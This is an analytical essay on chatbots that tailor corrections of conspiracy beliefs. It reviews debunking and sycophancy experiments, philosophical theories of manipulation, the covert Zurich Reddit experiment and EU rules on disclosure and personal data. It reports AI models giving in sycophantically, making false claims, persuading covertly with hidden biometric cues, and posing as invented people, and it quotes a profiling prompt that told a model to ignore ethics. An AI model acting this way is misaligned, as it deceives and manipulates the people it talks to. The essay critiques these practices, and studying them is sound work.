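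A language model can make false statements even when it argues for the right answer. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 did so in 4.8% of such conversations, compared with 35% for human advisers. Eleven of the 23 conversations with errors were about the billiard ball. In one, the model said Mount Everest would be about 0.15 millimetres high on a ball-sized Earth, when it would be about 0.04. The mistake didn't change the conclusion, but a believer who noticed one like it might dismiss the rest of the correction. Checking the claims in a correction doesn't catch faulty reasoning, which was common in GPT-4's explanations in *MisinfoEval*.

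Web access helps a model deal with recent events but exposes it to unreliable pages. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) warns that the answers of such assistants depend on the quality of what they find, how users phrase questions and what users believe. It adds that Russian disinformation has already entered Western AI systems. Tailoring could increase the risk of relying on unreliable pages if the model searches in the believer's own words, which may lead to the pages that convinced them.

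A more serious error would be to debunk something true. The instructions in these experiments assumed that the participant's theory was false, and usually it was. The automated check in the experiments by Costello and colleagues rated 91% of the theories false, 2% true, and the rest in between. But one common topic was whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which remains unresolved. A model instructed to argue that it didn't would have to overstate the evidence.

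In the 2024 study, belief did not fall among the few participants who named a real conspiracy, which suggests that accurate facts offer some protection. Requiring the model to be truthful might add more, since this led GPT-4o to abandon some of the false theories it was told to promote. However, when told to debunk theories, the model under this requirement did so in 99.5% of conversations. If about 2% of the theories were true, it probably argued against some true ones too. A public service would be safer if the model assessed the claim first and could answer that the person was right or that nobody knows.

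### Friendly answers are harder to doubt

A conversational style makes people less likely to notice when a chatbot gives false information. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar asked 477 people to send a sample question to what they thought was a new AI health assistant. It gave everyone false information, for example that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the information more credible when the assistant wrote more conversationally. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that this style suppresses the usual assumption that machines are mechanical and have no judgement of their own.

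Sundar adds that conversational answers address a person's particular question so closely that they seem "very tailored" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). If so, the feeling of getting a personal answer may raise trust whether or not the answer is good. The experiment had no group that got accurate information, so it can't show whether a conversational style helps false answers more than true ones.

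Liao and Sundar also tested ways of prompting people to check the information. A small warning icon alone did not lower its credibility. The information became less credible only to people who clicked a button to verify it, and nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did so.

In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 participants answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was right half the time, and could look anything up elsewhere. Those with a warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often than those with a neutral one. Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended more on the person than on the answer, with some checking everything and others nothing. People who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not.

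Experience with a model's bad advice also gives people little protection. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, a model discussed four questions with people, then tried to argue them out of a correct answer to another question that they were confident about. It succeeded with 48% of people if it had been wrong on all four earlier questions and 38% if it had been right on all four, a difference that could be due to chance. People learned to distrust the inaccurate model only when the researchers revealed the correct answer after each question, which cut its success rate to 21%. People don't get this feedback in ordinary conversations about topics such as the moon landings.

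Building rapport did little to make corrections more effective in the ablation experiments, so a warm manner offers a fact-checker a small benefit at best, and it may make the chatbot's errors harder to notice. It would be safer for the chatbot to be polite and link to its sources.

### When the model agrees too easily

A language model that tailors corrections can also fail by agreeing with the person it is supposed to correct. Models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy, and information about the user could strengthen this tendency. Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested this in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, using nine models and 500 invented user profiles that described features such as age, education and personality. The models answered the same questions with and without a profile, and another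 model judged the two answers. The table shows how often the judge chose the answer written with a profile, so 50% means the profile made no difference.

| Setting | More emotionally validating | More hedged | More accepting of how the user framed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 65.8% | 70.0% | 26.8% |
| Moral judgement | 63.8% | 68.3% | 50.9% |

Profiles made the models gentler both when giving personal advice and when debating. When giving advice, the models also became more willing to tell users that they were looking at the problem in the wrong way, but in debates they became less confident and more open to the user's view. Basic demographic details were enough to cause this, while an irrelevant passage about Washington, DC had no effect.

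Kelley and Riedl then had two copies of one model debate for ten rounds. The defending copy abandoned its position significantly more often when its opponent argued from personal experience, describing what they had witnessed and how the issue affected their family. Giving the defending copy its opponent's profile did not have this effect. Believers often argue from personal experience. If Maureen said that her late husband had worked in aerospace and never trusted NASA's story, a model might answer so tactfully that she thought it half agreed.

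On multiple-choice questions about law and philosophy, model accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points when the user claimed to believe strongly in a wrong answer. Adding a user profile made no consistent difference. For factual questions, the main risk comes from the person stating the belief, but a corrector needs them to state it in order to answer their reasons.

Models seem much less likely to give in when they have clear instructions. The defending model in the long debates had permission to reconsider, whereas models in the conspiracy experiments had instructions to argue that the theory was false, and they nearly always did. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, models also backed down less often when they were right, in only one of 1,467 conversations, compared with 8.0% when they were defending a wrong answer. Giving in is therefore a bigger risk when someone mentions a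 conspiracy theory to an ordinary chatbot that remembers personal details about them and has no instructions to correct anything.

Kelley and Riedl used only simulated users, so it is unclear how much real people would notice the gentler wording or be swayed by it. Still, a corrector has little reason to take the risk, because personality and demographic details have added little to corrections so far and may lead a model to write that the landings "may well" have happened when the evidence leaves no doubt. The designers could give the model Maureen's reasons without her profile, then check transcripts for whether its last message still makes clear that the landings were real.

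## When correcting someone becomes manipulating them

Suppose a chatbot convinces Maureen that the moon landings were real without telling her anything false. She might still object to how it changed her mind, for example if it inferred her religion from her posts and appealed to it, or left out a true fact because she might misread it. Philosophers disagree about whether such methods are manipulative, and therefore about which kinds of tailoring are acceptable.

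### Informing, persuading, manipulating and deceiving

Informing people means giving them facts without steering them towards a conclusion, while persuading them means trying to change what they believe or do. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken people's control over their own decisions. Deception is a form of manipulation that gives people false beliefs.

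A page explaining how a rod held up the flag on the moon would inform Maureen. A chatbot that used the rod to argue that the moon landings were real would try to persuade her. If it made her ashamed of her doubts, it would manipulate her. If it invented an engineer who remembered fitting the rod, it would deceive her, even though its conclusion was true.

Real conversations often mix legitimate persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who explains the health benefits of exercise but also shames a client about their body. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

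El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish the harm caused by persuasion's methods, or process harm, from the harm caused by its results. They find "little inherent process harm in personalisation" and rank it as less risky than building rapport or seeming human. They suggest that persuaders have a responsibility to fit rational arguments to their listener, since an argument in technical language that the listener can't follow isn't rational persuasion. But personalisation can make manipulation more effective, for instance by directing frightening messages at people prone to anxiety.

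### What the main theories imply for tailoring

In the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle divides most theories of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as bypassing people's reason, tricking them, or pressuring them.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) presents an influential theory that defines manipulation as hidden influence. It gives the example of someone who loves martinis but agrees that they shouldn't spend the evening drinking. Their friends secretly plan to share articles about alcohol and weight gain where the person will see them, and the person decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation because the friends hid what they were doing, even though the person agrees with the result.

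By that standard, a bot would be manipulating Maureen if it quietly filled her feed with accurate articles about the flag, but not if it announced its purpose and made the same points. The election-fraud experiment by Hopkins and colleagues also looks questionable, because the model was instructed to use people's values without them noticing.

Critics of the view that manipulation must be hidden object that nagging and guilt trips are usually obvious but still seem manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who recognises a guilt trip and gives in has acted on a bad reason, but has still made their own decision. Other philosophers have tried defining manipulation more broadly, as any influence other than reasoning, but that would include graphic pictures on cigarette packets, which few people consider manipulative.

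Theories based on trickery avoid some of these problems. They define manipulation as causing someone to make a mistake, such as adopting a false belief, feeling undeserved guilt, or focusing on something that hardly matters. On this view, tailoring is acceptable if it leaves Maureen with accurate beliefs, a fair idea of which evidence matters, and feelings that fit the facts, whether or not she knows how the model chose its arguments. But nagging is also hard to explain under these theories, because it can work without misleading anyone.

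Theories that treat manipulation as a form of pressure explain why nagging can be manipulative. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to stay on good terms. The patient could have refused, so this isn't coercion, but the doctor hasn't convinced them either. On these theories, whether a chatbot manipulates Maureen depends partly on whether she can easily end the conversation and whether the chatbot implies that only a fool would still disagree. What it knows about her matters mainly if it uses that knowledge to increase the pressure, for example by mentioning what her friends would think.

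Philosophers developed most theories of manipulation with people in mind. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation has to be intentional. But a developer who trains a model to produce whatever changes beliefs most could end up with a model that uses manipulative techniques nobody chose. The philosopher Michael Klenk suggests that people manipulate when they influence others without caring whether their method reveals good reasons. His view would let us hold the developer responsible for failing to check how the model persuades people.

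### The argument for answering people's own reasons

The moral case for tailored corrections can be set out in four steps:

1. The belief is false.
2. Giving people true and relevant reasons respects their judgement.
3. An answer to someone's own reasons is more relevant to them than a text written for everyone.
4. Therefore, a correction tailored to those reasons respects them more than a generic one does.

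This argument doesn't depend on tailored corrections working better than generic ones. Answering Maureen's question could be more respectful than giving her a generic page about the moon landings, even if the page lowered her belief just as much.

The argument requires the belief to be false, which is easy to accept for theories about the moon landings but harder for some of the others that people named in the experiments. It also requires the reasons to be true, and the models sometimes made false claims. In Popular Science's *How an AI ‘debunkbot’ can change a conspiracy theorist’s mind*, Gordon Pennycook, one of the researchers behind the 2024 study, argues that people are better off with mostly good evidence than with none. He may be right about the results of the conversation, but someone who changes their mind because of a false claim has reason to complain even if their new belief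 is correct.

Philosophers have often treated giving reasons as the model of respectful influence. For example, Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, describes persuading people on moral questions as an essential way of recognising that they can reason. But Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that even giving reasons can be paternalistic when the persuader distrusts someone's ability to think for themselves, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on something that is theirs to decide. Bondy (2024) argues instead that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is because it interferes with people's inquiries for their own good.

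The disagreement matters most when nobody has asked for a correction. Participants in the conspiracy experiments agreed to a conversation, but the researchers have also proposed a version of their chatbot for web forums. If the chatbot answered every post Maureen wrote about the flag, she could reasonably feel that someone didn't trust her to think about it alone. Giving true reasons most clearly respects people's judgement when they have invited the discussion and can end it.

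The more unusual someone's reasons are, the more relevant a tailored correction is compared with a generic one. Believers in the antisemitic theories that Rabb and colleagues studied made many claims that a generic correction would miss, but any good page about the moon landings covers the flag. The most relevant answer for Maureen also may not be the best evidence. The rod shows that the flag is no reason to suspect a hoax, while the rocks that astronauts brought back are direct evidence that they went. A respectful correction would address her point about the flag and then present the evidence from the rocks.

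The conclusion therefore holds in many cases, but only for tailoring to the reasons people give. Telling Maureen the same facts as a story of American courage doesn't answer anything she said, so this argument doesn't support tailoring by party, religion or personality. A generic page may be less relevant, but giving everyone the same page isn't disrespectful, because it treats every reader as able to judge the same evidence.

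### Choosing reasons because they work

A persuader can mislead people by showing them only the honest arguments that are likely to work on them. Mitchell (2024), in *A Too Intimate Internet*, imagines Peter, a politician who never lies and uses only well-supported arguments. Peter collects data about voters and shows each voter only the arguments most likely to convince them. Voters see only the part of his platform that suits them, but assume they have seen roughly all of it.

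Mitchell bases this objection on the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should give as much information as the conversation requires. Listeners normally assume that speakers follow it. Peter can't excuse himself by saying he had to be brief, because he sends each voter as many messages as he would have if he had shown everyone everything.

The best defense of tailoring is that choosing an argument because it answers someone's question is different from choosing it because it is likely to persuade them. Maureen asked about the flag, and explaining the rod answers her question. This defense applies to a model that responds to what she said. It doesn't apply to the system that Hackenburg and colleagues trained to use personal details to pick, from several replies, the one predicted to be most persuasive.

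Even a direct answer can mislead by leaving something out. In Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, "rational manipulation" has five conditions:

- the persuader is trying to convince someone of a claim
- the persuader sincerely believes the claim and thinks the evidence supports it
- the persuader knows a true fact that the listener might take as important evidence against it
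- the persuader deliberately leaves that fact out, to avoid misleading the listener
- the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission

A chatbot instructed to avoid anything that could encourage Maureen's doubts might not mention that NASA apparently erased its moonwalk tapes. This omission would meet all five conditions if she trusted the chatbot to give her the whole picture. It would do better to tell her both that the tapes were apparently erased and that copies survive.

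Breakey allows persuaders to put their best points first and to leave things out when they are short of time, but lack of time is a weaker excuse in a long discussion. A model that writes as much as a full article in one conversation can include a few facts that don't help its case.

Whether an omission counts as rational manipulation also depends on what people expect. People don't expect a salesperson to list a rival product's advantages, so leaving them out isn't rational manipulation. A similar defence would apply to a chatbot that openly argued one side, but people who read that an AI is "neutral and non-judgmental" have reason to expect a balanced account.

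Breakey also offers a "sunlight test", which persuasion passes if it could still work on a listener who understood and agreed to the method. The ablation experiments are partial evidence that the correction passes, because it still worked on participants who knew that the AI would try to change their minds. But nobody told them that the AI might leave out inconvenient facts, so the experiments don't show whether selective arguments would pass.

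### Arguing with a better-informed opponent

Maureen has read about the moon landings now and then, while the model can answer almost any objection immediately. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands a person's own scrutiny. Scrutiny doesn't protect people much if they can't tell a good answer from a fluent bad one. The experiments by Jones and colleagues showed that a model can often persuade people of a wrong answer, so being unable to rebut a model is weak evidence that it is right.

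People often accept arguments from others who know more, including doctors and mechanics, and we don't usually call that manipulation. Costello and colleagues suggest that human debunkers might be about as effective as the model if they could supply comparable evidence. If so, the model's advantage comes mainly from the evidence it supplies, and people can check much of that. To check it, they need sources they can open, time to look at them, and no pressure to concede before the conversation ends.

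A chatbot can leave more of the reasoning to the person. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tested a "street epistemologist" that encouraged conspiracy believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their own beliefs. Believers were less convinced afterwards, but so were those who reflected without talking to the chatbot. That suggests some people can revise their beliefs without a more skilled debater arguing against them. A chatbot's questions can still steer people if it asks only why they might be wrong and never what the official account leaves unexplained.

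### Who decides what is false

Someone has to decide that a belief is false before a chatbot tries to change it. In the conspiracy experiments, the researchers decided this in advance, through their instructions to the model. In public use, a health agency, the company that built the model, or whoever wrote the system prompt could decide. Each has its own interests, and the person being corrected may not know which of them decided.

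Philosophers call one version of this problem epistemic paternalism. It occurs when people who control information use their own judgement to improve what others believe, instead of letting them judge for themselves. Courts do this openly when they withhold evidence of a defendant's past misconduct from a jury. Jurors know that they may not be hearing everything. A person talking to a chatbot usually can't see what its operator has told it to withhold or treat as settled.

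Any correction requires someone to decide what is false, whether it is a generic fact-checking article or a message tailored to one person. Refusing to correct anything would leave people with whatever they happened to read. But a chatbot's operator can limit these decisions and let people challenge them. The operator could allow the model to argue only against claims that the evidence clearly contradicts, and have it lay out both sides of unsettled questions, such as whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The operator could also name the organisation responsible, publish the standard it used, and give people a way to report the chatbot's errors.

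These steps make mistakes easier to find, but they don't give the operator the right to correct everyone. A government could follow all of them and still classify a true accusation against itself as a conspiracy theory. It is safer for an organisation that the claim doesn't concern to make that decision.

### When one system corrects millions of people

Any reader can point out a mistake in a leaflet, and the agency can correct it for everyone. But a chatbot can make the same mistake in a million private conversations, and each person sees only their own conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues cite the lack of human review of so many conversations as one reason for caution about persuasive AI.

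People who doubt an official view are sometimes the first to notice that it is wrong. A chatbot could talk each of them out of their doubts separately, before they learned that others had seen the same problem. A single widely used model would also repeat its errors everywhere, whereas newspapers and fact-checkers don't all make the same mistakes, so they can correct one another.

One reply is that correcting a false belief doesn't end a worthwhile debate. People can agree that astronauts reached the moon and still argue about how much to spend on space travel. The conversations may also be more varied than a leaflet because they answer different people's reasons, but they can still lead everyone to the same mistaken conclusion. Using several independent systems would reduce that risk, as would publishing the main argument on each topic and letting outsiders examine a sample of conversations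 with the names removed. The experiments measured changes in individual beliefs, so they don't show how widespread use would affect public debate.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the three kinds of theory to cases where tailoring could be either helpful or manipulative.

| Case | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor answers a fear that a patient has expressed | Acceptable | Acceptable if the answer is accurate | Acceptable if the patient can comfortably refuse |
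| A message uses true facts selected to frighten an anxious reader | Manipulative if the reader can't tell why they received it | Manipulative if the fear is out of proportion | Probably not manipulative |
| A correction appeals to a religion that the model inferred | Manipulative if the reader doesn't know | Depends on whether the religious reason is a good one | Acceptable unless it threatens disapproval |
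| A model argues well for a mistaken official view | Acceptable if its purpose is clear | Depends on whose standard defines a mistake | Acceptable if the person can easily disagree or leave |

The easiest case is a doctor who explains what studies have found to a parent afraid that a vaccine will make their daughter infertile. Even then, how the doctor presents the facts can cause problems. Patients seem more willing to have an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% death rate, though the risk is the same. Some philosophers excuse the doctor's choice of framing because the figure has to be framed somehow. The encyclopedia entry counters that a passenger on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into people but still has no right to push a rival off. The doctor can avoid favoring one framing by giving both figures.

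In the second case, a model detects an anxious tone in a father's posts and sends him true stories of children who died of measles, without saying how common such deaths are. El-Sayed and colleagues say it is a form of fearmongering to treat isolated incidents as trends, and Susser and colleagues think targeting makes hidden influence worse. Fear can also be reasonable, as it is for smokers who see a picture of a diseased lung, but the father needs to know how likely the danger is to judge how worried to be. Theories that define manipulation only as pressure don't explain this case well, because he faces no penalty for disagreeing.

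Philosophers disagree more about the third case. Suppose a model infers Maureen's faith from her posts and tells her that accusing thousands of NASA engineers of lying is bearing false witness. Susser and colleagues would object if the model hid why it chose this appeal. The political theorist Keith Dowding would not count the appeal as ideal democratic persuasion, even if the model were open about it, unless the persuader also accepted the religious reason.

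Dowding's rule seems too strict. A doctor who isn't religious should be able to tell a worried patient that leaders of the patient's faith permit a vaccine, because that answers a question the patient cares about. But Maureen's faith has no bearing on whether the moon landings happened, and is relevant only if she raises a religious worry. The accusation is unfair only if the engineers were telling the truth, which is the point in dispute.

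In the last case, a health agency believes that a medicine is safe in pregnancy, and its chatbot reassures women who doubt it. The medicine later turns out to be harmful. Some philosophers who define manipulation as trickery decide what counts as a mistake by what the persuader believes, so they would say that the agency didn't manipulate anyone. Others go by the facts, so they would call the same conversations manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues say that rational persuasion can have a harmful outcome even when the process isn't harmful, as when someone recommends a nutritious meal for a child without knowing that the child is allergic to it.

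The answer changes if the agency has troubling reports and leaves them out because it thinks they would mislead people. That is rational manipulation in Breakey's sense, even if the agency is sincere, and it withholds information that might have let the women spot the mistake. Tailoring makes this worse because the model would give each woman a reassuring answer to her particular worry, including the women who were right.

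### Whether a good result can justify manipulation

Most philosophers don't think manipulation is always wrong. If an interrogator could find a hidden bomb only by playing on a suspect's emotions, few people would object. Many would still prefer a method without manipulation if one were available.

Someone correcting a false belief usually has an alternative to manipulation. In the ablation experiments, persuading people without evidence worked much less well than giving them evidence, so a corrector who manipulates people can't easily claim to have had no choice. An emergency might be different. If a mother is about to give her child a dangerous home remedy and evidence has failed to dissuade her, frightening her may be justified. Correcting Maureen's belief about the moon landings isn't urgent, so she can have time to check the answer.

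## Consent, disclosure and the use of personal data

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to argue with members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes their view, even partly, they award its author a "delta". The researchers' accounts replied to 1,061 posts without revealing that a model had written the replies, and some replies used personal details that another model had guessed from the poster's earlier posts.

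### What the Zurich experiment found

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous draft, describes three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, the models received only the title and text of the post. For a personalised one, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third kind came from a model trained on earlier replies that won deltas. Each time, the system drafted 16 replies, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament.

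| Replies | Share that earned a delta (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% (13 to 25) |
| Generic | 16.8% (12 to 23) |
| Trained on successful replies | 9.0% (5 to 14) |
| Ordinary users' replies | 2.7% (2 to 3) |

The researchers emphasised how far the models outperformed ordinary users. That comparison favours the models, because each reply was the best of 16 drafts and some replies described invented experiences. A delta is a public acknowledgement of a good argument, so it measures changes in belief less precisely than a belief rating does. The figures cover only 478 posts because the researchers excluded posts that users later deleted.

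The gain from personalisation was 1.2 percentage points. If the groups were about equal in size, the interval runs from roughly 7 points worse to 10 points better. The generic replies could also be tailored to the person, because people on r/changemyview explain their opinions and the models could respond to those reasons. The experiment therefore tested what a guessed profile adds once a model has the person's stated reasons. Like the election-fraud experiment by Hopkins and colleagues, it found no clear benefit.

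### Consent, deception and profiling

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. In April 2025 the moderators informed the members and complained to the university. Critics raised several distinct objections that would need different remedies.

| Objection | What the researchers did | What would have answered it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Experimented on people without asking them or the moderators | Recruiting volunteers, with the moderators' agreement |
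| Deception | Hid the use of AI and invented identities for the accounts | Labelling the accounts and inventing no life stories |
| Profiling | Guessed personal characteristics from old posts | Using only the post that the person wanted people to answer |

The ethics professor Peter Kirchschlaeger objected that the people involved had neither adequate information nor a chance to agree, as summarised in the University of Lucerne's *Nau.ch* (2025). The researchers replied that members of this forum ask for arguments against their views. That is a good answer to the worry that an uninvited correction is disrespectful, but asking for arguments isn't agreeing to take part in an experiment. The researchers also had alternatives. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a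 downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, and the moderators said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first.

The objection about deception covers the invented identities as well as the missing AI label. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers argued that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. Even if that is right, it doesn't justify the invented identities, since the experiment was designed to compare kinds of tailoring and could have done so without them. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, pointed out that the harm extends beyond the people who got the replies, because members may no longer trust that they are arguing with a person.

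Profiling would remain a problem even with labelled accounts. The users' old posts were public, but someone who mentions their city in one discussion and their age in another may not expect anyone to combine them. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions given to the profiling model. These falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and included the line "do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". A model can't check such a statement, so relying on it to refuse gives people little protection against whoever writes the prompt.

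The university's ethics committee had reviewed the study, called it "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding, and the researchers admitted they had broken the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. After the complaint, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the findings important. Reddit then banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Within days, the university said the researchers had decided not to publish and promised stricter reviews, including consultation with online communities before such experiments.

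### Does openness make a correction weaker?

The researchers assumed in their defence that people would have reacted differently if they had known. The evidence differs for each of the three things a corrector can disclose: that the writer is an AI, that it is trying to change someone's mind, and what it knows about that person.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI has had inconsistent effects. Boissin and colleagues found that it made no significant difference, while Ballot and colleagues found that it weakened the correction. In contrast, Tomaino (2026) describes studies in *From People to Prompts* in which a model argued with people about matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their opinions more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. Stanford GSB's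 *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* likewise reports that people were more open to opposing political messages when they believed an AI had written them.

Few people have strong feelings about what time of day to exercise, so Tomaino's result may not carry over to vaccines. If it did, it would have both benefits and drawbacks for a tailored correction. A believer who doesn't bother to object gives the model less to respond to, and may accept the correction without finding the argument convincing.

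Some labels have little effect because people don't notice them. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which an AI label barely changed what people thought of a short text about nutrition. Only about 42% of those who read the labelled text reported that it mentioned any source.

Telling people the aim of a correction seems to weaken it little. Corrections still worked in the "Overt" version of the ablation experiments, and the largest field experiment on hidden persuasion found almost no effect. In that experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second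 used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points.

The experiment shows that an open attempt to persuade can have a large effect, and that slipping arguments into everyday chats is a poor substitute. It doesn't show that openness itself makes an argument more persuasive, because people probably heard far more argument in the open version. That conversation was devoted to the topic, while the covert chatbot had to wait for it to come up. The experiment also concerned a policy opinion, and covert corrections of a false belief might do better or worse.

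Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into persuasive conversations. The same reasoning applies to corrections. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate receiving a message from accepting it. Disclosure could stop people from receiving a correction even if it has little effect on whether they accept it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), an experiment in the United States and Britain, asked participants to imagine a campaigner or an AI chatbot contacting them. It reports that people penalise outreach both for trying to persuade them and for using AI. Someone who believes a false claim and reads "this chatbot will try to change your mind" can close the page, which paid participants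 rarely do.

### Adapting to someone's heartbeat

A chatbot can also use information that people don't know they are giving. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 people wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held on a topic such as AI in education. In two of the conversations, the researchers gave the model the measurements and told it to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. They told participants about the sensing halfway through the session.

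Before people knew that the chatbot could use the measurements, they rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it did (interval 0.66 to 2.17). Over the whole session, their opinions moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations where it used the measurements and 26% of those where it did not.

The heart rates may not explain this, because when the researchers removed the measurements, they also removed the instructions to infer a state and choose a tone. Either change could have made the difference. With sensing on, the model also asked fewer questions and made more direct statements. A fairer comparison would give the model the same instructions with somebody else's heart rate. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the study had only 24 participants.

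After the researchers revealed the sensing, its advantage in rated persuasiveness fell to 0.33 points and was no longer significant, but its association with actual opinion change did not detectably drop. Because the revelation always came at the midpoint, tiredness or familiarity could also have affected the later ratings. Disclosure also has a limit, since people who know that a device is measuring their pulse still may not know which sentences the data influenced. One participant said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." Wei and colleagues therefore recommend showing when the data are in use and offering a version of the service that works without them.

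### What a corrector needs to know

Tailoring a correction to someone's reasons for a belief is the least intrusive approach, because people can type those reasons into the conversation themselves and choose what to include. They can see why the model has the information and what it does with it. Even so, people often reveal more than the correction requires. Someone explaining a fear of vaccines may mention a miscarriage, a relative's illness or their faith, and all of it ends up in the transcript.

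Tailoring a correction to someone's politics, religion or personality requires finding out what these are. The corrector can ask, which takes the person time and may seem odd on a page about measles, or it can infer the answers from posts, purchases or contacts without involving them. If people don't know about a guess, they can't correct it. The Zurich profiling model could answer "unknown", but its other answers may still have been wrong, and the draft reports no check against what the users would have said about themselves.

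Wearing a sensor is different because people can't choose what their pulse reveals. They can only refuse to be measured, and only if they know about the measurement.

### European rules in December 2026

The European Union has the most detailed rules on these questions. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

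These conditions are hard to meet. A chatbot that used a false story to persuade someone to get a safe vaccine would be deceptive, but it would be hard to show that the vaccination caused significant harm. The law therefore permits some corrections that would be wrong under most philosophical theories of manipulation.

A separate duty to disclose the use of AI is easier to breach. Article 50 of the Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that the duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Cases where the use of AI is obvious are exempt, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya describes this exception as limited in *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines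 mean for providers and deployers*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments from July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act but not this duty. It gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated text, images and sound. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, states that this delay doesn't apply to systems that interact directly with people.

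The duty is to disclose that the system is an AI, but not what it is for. A chatbot could disclose that it is an AI, call itself neutral and follow hidden instructions to persuade, as in the standard conspiracy experiments, without breaching this particular duty. People who read a generic article may not even be told that AI wrote it. An organisation that publishes AI-written text to inform the public must normally disclose the use of AI, but not if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

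Anyone who uses a system that infers emotions from biometric data, such as pulse or pupil size, has an additional duty to tell the people exposed to it. A company that copied the hidden half of the headset experiment in a commercial product would therefore probably break the law.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal information. It gives special protection to data about health, political opinions, religious beliefs and ethnic origin, and forbids organisations from processing it unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, healthcare, or public-health work that has a basis in law. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the protection also covers information that reveals such things indirectly, so a guess about someone's religion based on their posts is protected too. Another exception covers facts that people have manifestly made public.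 It may apply to a user who announces their party, but is unlikely to cover a profile that a model assembles from 100 comments.

Personality scores usually fall outside the special categories of personal data, but the ordinary rules still apply. An organisation needs a legal basis for using the scores, must tell people what it is doing, may collect only the data its stated purpose requires, and can't freely reuse that data for something else. If a personality questionnaire doesn't make a correction more effective, the organisation would find it hard to argue that it needs the answers.

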